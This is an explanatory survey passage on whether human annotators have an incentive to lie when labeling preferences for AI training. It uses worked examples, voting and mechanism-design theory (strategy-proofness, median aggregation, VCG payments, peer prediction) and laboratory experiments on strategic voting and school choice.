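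Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to estimate how large the loss is for real preferences. The chatbot dataset, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) and contains 233,319 comparisons of AI responses by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses each, described the AI responses by 15 features, and estimated how much weight each annotator gave each feature. They then calculated what each person would get from different ways of combining the preferences.

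| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| AI responses (Community Alignment) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who gets donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.60 means a split of 80 to 20. The loss is relative to the model with the highest total welfare. It grows as agreement falls, as expected, although four datasets can't establish much of a pattern. The loss of about a quarter for AI responses is substantial but far below the worst case, because these data rarely include a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a majority with mild ones.

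Some annotators in the Community Alignment data would do worse than under a coin toss with either random dictatorship or ordinary pooled learning. The paper therefore describes a third method, which guarantees everyone a minimum level of utility and maximises total utility subject to that. It gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The paper doesn't prove that this method is strategy-proof, and annotators would presumably have reason to overstate how badly a model serves them.

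These figures depend on the linear model, which predicted 74.5% of the annotators' held-out choices. Adding squared features raised accuracy slightly, and under that richer model, a developer who relied on the linear one would lose 4% of the welfare. Zhang and colleagues had asked a language model for four responses that "represent diverse values", so annotators probably disagreed more than they would over typical pairs, and random dictatorship might lose less welfare on ordinary data. The calculations also assume that every label is honest. They estimate how much welfare is lost by using a strategy-proof rule, but don't test whether people would label any differently under it.

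### Ruth's swap under weak and strong optimisation

In the earlier example, Ruth, Omar and Lena's honest rankings produce a three-way tie. Suppose Ruth values the blunt answer at 1, the letter at 0.9 and the caveats at 0. If she swaps her top two, the letter again gets four wins, the caveats three and the blunt answer two, with fitted scores of 0.468, 0 and −0.468.

What Ruth gets depends on how the system uses these scores. A policy trained until it can improve no further gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. A small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. The table assumes that the starting model was equally likely to write any of the three answers.

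| How the system uses the scores | Ruth's utility if honest | Ruth's utility if she swaps |
|---|---|---|
| It always returns the top response, with ties going to the caveats | 0 | 0.900 |
| It trains a policy with penalty strength 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.892 |
| It trains a policy with penalty strength 1 | 0.633 | 0.640 |
| It trains a policy with penalty strength 10 | 0.633 | 0.632 |
| It draws two responses at random and chooses between them with the fitted probability | 0.633 | 0.622 |

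Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse the case in the bottom row. Ruth's utility, measured relative to a coin toss, falls from 0 to about −0.011. The swap makes the model more likely to choose the letter over the caveats, which raises her utility on that query by 0.103. But it also makes the blunt answer more likely to lose to the caveats, which lowers her utility by 0.115, and to the letter, which lowers it by 0.022. The total over the three equally common queries is −0.033, which equals the direct loss from her one false label, because that label moved a third of the labels on one pair towards a response she values at 0.1 less.

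With a strong penalty, the caveats' probability stays close to one third, so the swap mostly moves probability from the blunt answer to the letter, which Ruth likes slightly less. With a weak penalty, the letter also takes probability from the caveats, and Ruth gains far more from this than she loses from the blunt answer becoming less likely. The two effects balance at a penalty strength of about 1.47. A strong penalty keeps her honest partly because her labels then have little effect. At strength 10, her lie raises the letter's probability only from 33.3% to 34.9%.

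In the bottom row, the three responses appear with probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, in proportion to their Borda scores. The Borda count is therefore manipulable if a system returns the top scorer, but strategy-proof if it draws a response with probability proportional to its score. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists such lotteries among the known strategy-proof rules. However, they are a poor way to find the best response. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) points out that with three candidates, such a lottery may pick the Borda winner barely more than a third of the time.

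At penalty strength 1, the policy's odds between any two responses equal the fitted odds, but the result for pairs doesn't carry over because the policy chooses among all three responses at once. The letter's probability is then 49.6%, compared with 44.4% when the system draws a pair first, and the labeler benefits from the swap.

The strategy-proof result also fails if users' queries differ from the training queries. If annotators label all three pairs but users only choose between the letter and the caveats, Ruth's swap raises the letter's chance from 50% to 61.5%. Her utility rises by 0.103 with no offsetting loss, because the blunt answer is never offered. The result also doesn't apply to a system that always picks the higher-scoring response of a pair. If ties go to the caveats first, then the letter, then the blunt answer, the swap improves Ruth's utility relative to a coin toss from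 −0.333 to −0.033.

Ruth's ranking alone doesn't determine whether she gains by lying. If she valued the letter at 0.6, the swap would benefit her only at penalty strengths below about 0.24. If she valued it at 0.5 or less, the swap would never help her under this policy, because honest labeling produces equal scores and so an equal chance of each answer, which she would like at least as much as a certain letter. If the system instead returns the top response, she gains from the swap however little she values the letter, as long as she prefers it to the caveats.

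### How hard developers optimise

Published training runs are much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set the penalty strength between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy fully trained at a strength of 0.1 produces that response 99.9999% of the time. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three strengths and got the best results at 0.03. Developers have gone lower when a program can check the answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a shift in such work from 0.04 to 0.001, and in several cases to no penalty. Those runs don't use preference labels, and there is more reason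 to keep the penalty with a learned reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that without a penalty, the policy always returns the Borda winner.

In a larger group, one person gains from lying only under stronger optimisation. If thirteen copies of Ruth's trio labelled the same responses, a swap by one of the 39 annotators would benefit her at penalty strengths below about 0.11, which still includes the whole usual range. At 0.03, it would raise her utility from 0.633 to 0.705. With 300 annotators, the threshold would be about 0.014, near the bottom of the range. These figures assume an exact tie among the honest scores, which gives a single annotator unusual influence.

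Penalty strengths aren't fully comparable between projects, because a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores, which developers can rescale. The formula describes a policy that has finished improving, but real training may stop well short of that. The starting model also affects the result, because a response it almost never writes may stay rare even with a high score.

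Developers can also optimise without retraining the policy, by having it write several responses and returning the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of responses as another control on the strength of optimisation. If the policy writes each of the three answers with equal probability and the system breaks ties at random, Ruth's swap lowers her utility to 0.611 when the system picks the best of two responses, but raises it to 0.670 when it picks the best of only three.

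Models' output is consistent with this account, though it is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences among AI responses varied widely. The English answers of 21 language models expressed a much narrower range of values, which covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. A system that reproduced the shares of people's labels would have given more varied answers. Other stages of training could also explain the uniformity. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared 105 models, cites conflicting evidence about which stage is responsible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained to imitate examples can be more varied than the examples, but it also reports that training on preferences reduces variety.

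The conditions for the strategy-proof result are more plausible for a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two charities receives a food donation, if it decides by weighted lottery. They are less plausible for a chatbot, because it can choose among countless responses and its developers want the best one.

Slocum and colleagues designed a training method, Soft Preference Learning, that lets developers control the variety of a policy's responses separately from its closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the policy produces two competing responses in proportion to the shares of people who prefer them. With a neutral starting model, that setting corresponds to a penalty strength of 1 in the table, so Ruth would still gain slightly from her swap when three responses compete. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between that setting and ordinary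 training. They suggest that when disagreement among annotators is mostly error, favouring the majority beyond its share of the labels helps to filter the error out. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset used for training, and Slocum and colleagues cite work attributing much of that to random noise. If they are right, developers have a good reason to optimise hard, even though annotators then gain more by lying.

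## Training methods and payments designed to reward honest labels

Developers who want to optimise hard can still try to remove the incentive to lie by changing how they combine people's labels or how they pay annotators. Some proposed methods offer stronger guarantees than a regret-free rule, but they rest on assumptions that often fail for chatbots, for example that annotators care only about money or that someone will later learn the right answer.

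### How one annotator can ruin a policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues study annotators who care about the trained policy. As in the linear setting described earlier, each annotator has their own weights on a known list of features. Each annotator receives a fixed set of pairs to compare. An honest annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, while a dishonest one picks other weights and then labels as if those were their true ones. The developers fit weights to each annotator's labels separately, then combine them.

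The simplest way to combine annotators' preferences is to pick the policy with the highest total value across annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can make this method fail almost completely. Suppose eleven annotators judge two responses, a letter and a blunt answer. Ten of them care only about detail, which they value at 1 per unit, and the letter has about one unit of it. The eleventh, Ruth, cares only about directness, also at 1 per unit, and the blunt answer has 0.01 units of it. The blunt answer also has nearly one unit of emoji, which nobody cares about. With honest labels, the letter wins by about 10 to 0.01.

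Ruth instead labels as if she cared only about emoji, at a strength of 10, the most the method allows. The blunt answer's total becomes 9.9995 and the letter's is 9.9990, so the blunt answer wins. Ruth gains 0.01 and her colleagues lose about 10 in total.

Each of the ten colleagues has a preference only a tenth as strong as the method permits, so one report at full strength can match all ten. If their preferences for detail were at full strength, the letter would score about 100 and the lie would fail.

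### Why any strategy-proof method can do badly

A strategy-proof method would stop Ruth, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any such method can produce a policy $k$ times worse than the best one. They turn the training method into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem:

1. Take an election with $k$ voters and treat the alternatives as responses to one prompt. Give each response a feature of its own, so that annotators' weights can put the responses in any order.
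2. Let every annotator value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and all the others at almost 0.
3. Elect whichever response the training method picks. If the method is strategy-proof, so is this voting rule. It must therefore be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.
4. Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator puts the letter first and the blunt answer second, while everyone else puts the blunt answer first and the letter last. The letter wins with a total value of 1, although the blunt answer is worth almost $k$.
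5. If only two responses can ever win, suppose everyone agrees that two other responses are the best. The winner is then worth almost nothing.

Choosing by lottery doesn't help. Suppose $k$ annotators all have different favourites but share a second choice. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1 in total, even though the shared second choice is worth nearly $k$. The lottery could also include rules that choose between two fixed responses, but if there are many compromises, such rules must almost always miss some of them.

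The strategy-proof result for pooled labels is compatible with this theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes the two as complementary, because annotators who label without noise can change which response they choose but not how often they choose it. Each query in that setting also has only two responses, and the impossibility proof requires more than two. The factor of $k$ is a worst case, and the loss under random dictatorship on real chatbot data is far smaller, at about a quarter.

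### Taking the median of annotators' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting what policies can do. They assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, so that any combination of levels within the features' ranges is possible. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's labels.
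2. Around each annotator's fitted weights, mark out a region that very probably contains the true ones.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Since the true weights could lie anywhere in the regions, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy that does best.

If the developers knew the reported weights exactly, this method would be strategy-proof. The best policy would push each feature as high as possible if its median weight was positive and as low as possible if it was negative, so annotators would in effect decide each feature by majority vote. Suppose five annotators weight detail at 3, 1, −1, −1 and −1. The median is −1, so the policy minimizes detail. If the first annotator reports 300 instead of 3, the average rises from 0.2 to 59.6, but the median stays at −1.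 An annotator can change the median's sign only by reporting the wrong sign for their own weight, which pushes the policy away from what they want.

The assumption that features are independent is a strong one, since more detail usually makes a response longer. It also fails whenever a policy has to choose among a few distinct responses, because making one more likely makes the others less likely. Ruth's earlier swap then succeeds against the median too, for example when each response again has its own feature, the three annotators value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0, and ties are broken in favour of the caveats.

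| Response | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Median | Median if Ruth swaps her top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Blunt answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Caveats | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ruth's honest labels lead to the caveats, her last choice, when the swap would have led to the letter, so she regrets labeling honestly. When the features aren't independent, the median method fails even the weaker standard of regret-freeness.

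Developers never know the weights exactly, and this leaves a small incentive to lie. With $n$ labels per annotator and $d$ features, annotator $i$ can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs that annotator $i$ compared give little information about some policy that might result. Annotators can't influence it, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels. Four times as many labels halve the bound. The constant $C$ can be large, because near-certain labels reveal little about how strong a preference is. If responses can be worth up to 5 to an annotator, it includes a factor of about 150.

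The remaining lie, exaggerating a true preference, is fairly harmless. An annotator who slightly prefers detail may, by chance, give labels that suggest the opposite, and exaggerating makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't weaken their bound on lost welfare.

That bound on the average loss per annotator has two parts:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

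Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second part grows with the number of annotators, so if the team doubles, each person must provide about four times as many labels to keep it constant. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 annotators judged only about 20 to 30 pairs each.

The proof that the first part shrinks as the team of annotators grows relies on the median approaching the average. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 10% of people weight detail at 10 and the rest at −1. The average is 0.1, so more detail would raise total welfare. But in any large group the median is −1, so the policy cuts detail, and adding annotators does not reduce the resulting loss.

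### Why MaxMin-RLHF leaves annotators with regret

MaxMin-RLHF (Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors, 2024) trains the policy to maximise value for whoever it serves worst. A counterexample from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that, unlike the rank-based maxmin rule, this method is not regret-free.

Suppose the letter has half a unit each of directness and politeness, and the blunt answer has three quarters of a unit of directness and no politeness. Ruth values directness at 1 and politeness at 0, while Omar values both at ½. Ruth lies by labeling as if she valued politeness at −1.

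| | Letter | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ruth | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Omar | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower value if both are honest | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| Value to Ruth that her false labels imply | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower value if Ruth lies | 0 | **0.375** |

The letter wins when the labels are honest, and the blunt answer wins when Ruth labels falsely. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the example to show that the method isn't strategy-proof, but it also fails the regret standard. When Ruth is honest and sees the letter win, she has the worse of the two possible results, so lying could not have hurt her whatever Omar's labels were, and it would have helped her with the labels he gave.

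The example assumes that the method picks a single response and estimates the weights perfectly. If the method can randomize among responses, honest labels still produce only the letter, but Ruth's lie produces the blunt answer four times in seven, which raises her value from 0.5 to about 0.64.

Under the rank-based maxmin rule, Ruth would rank the blunt answer first and Omar would rank the letter first. Each response would be last on one ballot, and the fixed order would settle the tie. Ruth could change her ballot only by ranking the letter first, which can't help her. She can't use a ranking to claim that she hates the letter. MaxMin-RLHF compares the losses people report, so she gains by overstating hers.

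### Charging annotators for their influence

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, a standard tool in auction theory, discourage exaggeration by charging each person for the harm that their report does to everyone else. Suppose three annotators would each pay $1 to have the letter instead of the blunt answer, a fourth would pay $1 to have the blunt answer, and Ruth would pay $4 for the blunt answer. The blunt answer wins by $5 to $3. Without Ruth, the letter would have won by $3 to $1, so she pays the difference of $2. If the blunt answer were worth only $1.50 to her, she could still win by claiming $4, but she would pay $2 and lose $0.50 overall.

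VCG payments normally require people to state values in money. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) estimate these values from pairwise comparisons instead. Their example is an electricity network that asks households to shift their power use. Each household wants its payment to exceed its costs by as much as possible. The network fits a Bradley-Terry model to each household's comparisons, then uses the results to calculate the plan for shifting power use and the payments.

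Landolt and colleagues prove that after $K$ comparisons per household, a household can gain by lying at most an amount roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, whatever the other households do. The chosen plan is similarly close in cost to the cheapest one. Unlike the median method, theirs loses almost no welfare and doesn't need independent features. It avoids the limits of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because money gives everyone a common unit in which to trade.

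The network can convert the frequency of a choice into an amount of money only if it is known how noisy people's choices are. A harder problem for annotation is that people would be buying influence over a chatbot. Developers could deduct the charges from wages, but annotators who could afford to lose more would have more say. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

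### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Instead of charging annotators for influence, developers could let them earn it. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who want as much weight as possible in the developers' average over many rounds. In each round, workers report how likely it is that one response is better than another. The platform later learns the right answer and multiplies each worker's weight by

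$$1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{truth})^2$$

where the truth is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. If a round includes several prompts, the platform averages the squared errors.

Workers scored by squared error do best by reporting what they believe. A worker who thinks an outcome has a 70% chance and reports $q$ expects an error of $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$. This is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 if the worker claims certainty ($q=1$). Some familiar alternatives can reward dishonest reports. If the platform estimates the truth from the workers' own reports, they gain by siding with the majority. If it shrinks each worker's weight exponentially with their error, some gain by exaggerating.

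Hao and Duan also prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the platform's total error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With ten workers and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.1 per round, compared with an error of 0.25 per round for a worker who always answers "50%".

The method depends on the platform learning the true answer. The paper's examples are questions such as whether a road was congested, which sensors can show a little later. Sensors can't show whether a letter or a blunt answer serves a tenant better, so the method suits annotators who give evidence about facts, not those who represent the public. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that, in a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan on the same idea, annotators want to sway the estimated preferences and not the final policy. An annotator who cared about the policy could gain weight by answering honestly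 about traffic, then use it to influence questions of style.

### Paying annotators to agree with one another

Peer prediction needs no right answers, because it pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons that uses three annotators and three responses. Suppose Ruth compares the letter with the refusal. One colleague compares the caveats with the refusal, and another compares the caveats with the letter. If the letter really is better than the refusal, the caveats are more likely to beat the refusal than to beat the letter. Write $s=1$ if an annotator prefers the first response in their pair and $s=-1$ otherwise. Ruth's payment is

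$$s_{\text{Ruth}}\,s_{\text{first colleague}}-s_{\text{Ruth}}\,s_{\text{second colleague}}$$

Her colleagues prefer the caveats to the refusal and the letter to the caveats. She earns $1+1=2$ if she honestly labels the letter as better, but loses 2 if she labels the refusal as better, as she originally planned.

The paper proves that an annotator earns the most by being honest if the others are honest. No equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more than honesty. Annotators who all ignore the responses earn nothing on average, though annotators who all reverse their labels earn as much as honest ones. In a test on 249 people's rankings of sushi, more than 75% of the people would have earned a positive amount for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The only lie tested for a single person was answering at random, and the researchers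 had picked people of similar background.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole rankings. For each pair of responses, an annotator gains a point if another annotator ranks the pair the same way and loses a point otherwise. If the others are honest, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, so it is also the best choice for annotators who only need a certain score to be rehired. The proof assumes that, for each pair, annotators think another annotator is more likely to agree than disagree with their honest opinion.

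Ruth's group of five shows what happens when this condition fails. Assume the other four rank honestly.

| Ruth's ranking | Points from the colleague who agrees with her | Points from the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, letter, caveats, refusal (honest) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Blunt, caveats, refusal, letter (her original lie) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Letter, blunt, caveats, refusal (the majority's ranking) | 4 | 18 | 22 |

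The payments make Ruth's original lie expensive, but they also reward her for hiding her real preference. She knows that most of her colleagues prefer the letter, so her honest opinion on that pair is in the minority. *Carrot and Stick* gives a similar warning about polarised subjects such as politics. It also assumes that annotators care only about pay and don't want to distort the ranking, whereas Ruth lies because she does want to distort it.

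Annotators can also agree without reading anything. If everyone submits the same fixed ranking, they agree perfectly and earn at least as much as they would by being honest. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each annotator so that they have nothing to coordinate on. Annotators have coordinated this way under older versions of peer prediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors in which online workers repeatedly played a peer prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and people with no financial reason to be honest told the truth more often than these workers did.

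### When annotators can copy an AI

Annotators increasingly see an AI's suggested label before giving their own, and accepting it is easiest. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a worker who wants pay but dislikes effort. Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so if workers earn a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed to keep them checking grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The result also covers payments for agreeing with other annotators.

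One solution is for developers to make the AI's suggestion wrong on a random share $\rho$ of items and pay a bonus $b$ for each planted error that a worker corrects. Suppose that effort $e$, between 0 and 1, is also the chance of catching an error, and that it costs the worker the equivalent of $e^2/2$. If developers instead paid for each correct answer, getting an effort of 0.5 would take a reward of 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. With planted errors the worker chooses $e=\rho b$, so a bonus of 10 on 5% of items produces the same effort however accurate the AI is, at an expected cost of 0.25 per item.

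The developers must know the right answer for each planted item, and workers must not be able to tell which items are planted. The bonus rewards attention rather than honesty about preferences. It would catch an annotator who accepts a suggestion that the refusal is better than the letter, but Ruth could correct every planted error and still lie about the other items.

Planted questions are also impractical when ordinary users supply the labels, because users choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead give each user answers from two different models and estimate attentiveness from how often the user picks the model that people generally prefer. If 70% of careful choices favour one model, a user who picks it half the time looks like someone clicking at random, so the developers drop that user's labels. They would also drop the labels of a careful user who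 sincerely prefers the other model's style about half the time, and would keep those of a liar who usually picks the popular model.

### What these methods cost compared with a regret-free rule

| Method | What annotators are assumed to want | What developers must have | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of fitted weights | A policy they like | Known features that can vary independently, and many labels per person | Lying gains little, whatever others do |
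| VCG payments | A good result after payments | Known features, and the noise level of people's choices | Lying gains little, whatever others do |
| Weights based on accuracy | Influence | The right answers, eventually | Honesty maximises expected influence |
| Payment for agreement | Money | Overlapping comparisons from similar people | Honesty pays best if others are honest |
| Bonuses for planted errors | Money for little effort | The right answers to planted items | Workers keep checking, however good the AI is |
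| Maxmin or veto rule | A winning response they like | Full rankings or vetoes from enough people on the same responses | Honest annotators who learn only the winner have no regret |

For annotators with Ruth's motives, the main alternatives to a regret-free rule are the median method and VCG payments. Under both, honest labeling remains in her interest even if she knows exactly what her colleagues think, which isn't true of a regret-free rule. But both require developers to describe responses by known features and collect enough labels to estimate each person's weights. A regret-free rule needs no features, money or right answers, but it requires secret tallies and gives only one winner per prompt.

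A regret-free rule can also avoid the welfare loss in the impossibility theorem. Suppose three annotators have different favourites among four responses but share a second choice, and each values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and the rest at 0. Any dictatorship, random or not, gives a total value of 1. The maxmin rule picks the shared second choice, for a total of 2.7.

It isn't guaranteed to do so well, because rankings don't show how much people care. In the earlier example with 40 annotators, maxmin picks the blunt answer because of one person's ranking, although the other 39 rank the letter first. If everyone values the blunt answer at 0.01 and the 39 value the letter at 1, the total value falls from at least 39 to 0.4. Even a dictator's favourite would have been worth at least 1. The veto rule can do just as badly because it isn't efficient.

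## Experiments on voters, on regret and on people who know they are training an AI

Proofs about voting rules and payments establish what people would gain or lose by lying, but not whether people act accordingly. Economists have studied this in laboratories by paying participants according to the result of a vote or a match. The researchers know from the payments what each participant really prefers, so they can count the false ballots.

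### Lying with and without sight of the other ballots

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested how many people use Ruth's trick of ranking the main rival last under the Borda count. They recruited 144 people in Bonn, nearly all undergraduates, to vote in groups of three on four alternatives. Each voter gave the alternatives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a fixed order settled ties. Voter A was paid most for *a*, then *b*, *c* and *d*; voter B for *b*, then *a*, *c* and *d*; and voter C for *c*, then *b*, *a* and *d*.

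B and C knew only their own payments. A also knew how the other two ranked the alternatives and, in half the sessions, saw the ballots they had just cast. The table shows the totals when B and C vote honestly.

| Alternative | A is honest | A moves *b* to the bottom | A moves *b* to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 9 | **9** | 8 |
| *b* | **10** | 8 | **11** |
| *c* | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| *d* | 3 | 5 | 3 |

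A earns an extra 5 units of the laboratory's currency, worth €1.50, by moving *b* to the bottom and ranking *d* second and *c* third. But *a* then leads by only one point, so if B had swapped *a* and *c*, the same lie would have elected *c* and cost A 6 units.

When A could see the ballots, about half of those who could gain by lying did so. When A knew only the rankings, about 14% cast a ballot that would have elected *a* if the others were honest. The definition of regret-free truth-telling assumes that voters avoid a lie that might backfire, and most voters who knew only the rankings did avoid this one, but about half of those who could gain by lying also held back when they could see the ballots and faced no risk.

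Few of them were honest, though. Among voters who knew only the rankings, about 24% submitted their true order and 47% moved *b* to the top, above their favorite, to protect their second choice. One wrote afterwards that they wanted to avoid ending up with only their third or fourth choice. Kube and Puppe call this satisficing, or settling for a good enough result. The caution was reasonable, because only about 75% of the uninformed voters were honest. If B and C each had a 75% chance of being honest, independently, both would be honest only 56% of the time.

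A regret-free rule does not prevent this kind of lie, in which voters accept a lower chance of getting their favourite in return for safety. If Ruth did the same, she would label the letter as better than the blunt answer, and the data would overstate support for the response that was already ahead. Quality checks that look for agreement among annotators would probably not catch her.

Some misreporting had no apparent strategic purpose. In a follow-up with 96 new participants, nobody had any information about the others, and everyone knew this. About 73% of participants in B's and C's roles voted honestly, almost the same share as before, as did 81% in A's role. Questionnaire comments suggested that some participants felt they ought to do more than report what they liked, having made the effort to come. A study of strategic labelling would need a comparison group with no reason to lie, because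 a quarter of its rankings might be false even without a strategic motive.

How honestly people vote also depends on the voting rule. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, the Borda count and approval voting, which lets people approve as many alternatives as they like. Plurality produced the most honest votes and the Borda count the fewest. Neither plurality nor Borda is regret-free with three or more voters and alternatives, so the regret standard can't explain the difference. Best responses, meaning votes that serve the voter best given how the others behave, were also most common under plurality, where the best response is often the honest vote.

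### Honesty under a school-choice mechanism that is only regret-free

The most relevant comparison for the regret standard comes from school choice. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students when they make the offers, but it can waste places. Suppose three schools have one place each, and Ana, Ben and Cara all rank School 3 last. Ana and Ben rank School 1 first, while Cara ranks School 2 first. School 1 gives priority to Cara, then Ana, then Ben. School 2 gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cara.

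1. Ana and Ben apply to School 1, which keeps Ana. Cara applies to School 2.
2. Ben applies to School 2 and displaces Cara.
3. Cara applies to School 1 and displaces Ana.
4. Ana applies to School 2 and displaces Ben, who ends up at School 3.

Ben's brief hold on School 2 did not help him, but it kept Ana and Cara from getting their first choices. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, students can agree in advance to waive priorities that don't help them. If Ben agrees, Ana gets School 1, Cara gets School 2 and Ben still gets School 3. *Regret Free Truth Telling In School Choice with Consent* shows that this mechanism is regret-free but not strategy-proof.

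*School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) compared the two mechanisms. In the main experiment, 500 people in groups of five competed for five schools with one place each, over 20 rounds. Participants saw everyone's payments and priorities but got no advice about honesty. Nobody could gain by lying under either mechanism in this market, so the researchers ran two more markets, with 470 people, in which some participants could gain by lying under the adjusted mechanism. They counted participants as honest only if they ranked all five schools in their true order of preference.

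Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, later tested both mechanisms on parents.

| Experiment | Honest under deferred acceptance | Honest under the adjusted mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Cerrone and colleagues, nobody can gain by lying | 44% | 67% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, some can gain, first market | 55% | 70% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, some can gain, second market | 55% | 64% |
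| Freer and colleagues, parents | 26% | 29% |

In all three of the earlier markets, people were more honest under the mechanism with the weaker guarantee. Cerrone and colleagues suggest several reasons, which their design could not separate. The adjusted mechanism is complicated, so participants who couldn't see how to beat it may have just told the truth. They may also have trusted it because it produces better placements, and people in the roles that gained most from the adjustment were more honest. A feeling of control may also have helped. In the main experiment, 71% were honest when they could opt in to waiving priorities, compared with 62% when the researchers imposed the waivers.

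Regret-freeness itself probably did not make people honest. Deferred acceptance is also regret-free, because it is strategy-proof. The proof that the adjusted mechanism is regret-free assumes that students know little about one another, but these participants saw everyone's preferences. The extra honesty seems to have come mainly from people with nothing to gain by lying. In the first of the two markets where lying could help, participants in one role could gain by swapping two schools. They misreported more than anyone else under both mechanisms, and the adjusted mechanism did not significantly reduce their misreporting. The same was true of one of the two roles that could gain in the second market.

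The parents' results weaken the finding further. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England and assigned 108 to each of three mechanisms. In groups of 18, the parents competed for 18 places at seven schools, earning £55 for a first choice and £2 for a last. They ranked the schools once, knowing their own priority at each school and how many people would earn the most there, but not anyone's full preferences. The gap between the mechanisms was only three percentage points. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from 9 points in favour of deferred acceptance to 15 points in favour of the adjusted mechanism. This range excludes the largest gap in the earlier study but not the smallest.

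The lower honesty rate among parents is less meaningful than it seems, because an exact match is harder with seven schools, which allow 5,040 rankings, than with five, which allow only 120. Earlier experiments on deferred acceptance alone found honesty rates from 16% to more than 90%, depending on the design. Confusion about the rules doesn't fully explain the false rankings, since about 88% of the parents passed a quiz on how their mechanism worked. Many of these rankings followed simple habits, such as moving a school down because it seemed out of reach.

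Misreporting gave 13% of parents a worse placement under deferred acceptance and 27% under the adjusted mechanism. It never improved a placement, although at least one role could have gained from it under the adjusted mechanism. People who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were less honest, so developers can't assume that able annotators will recognize when honesty is their best strategy.

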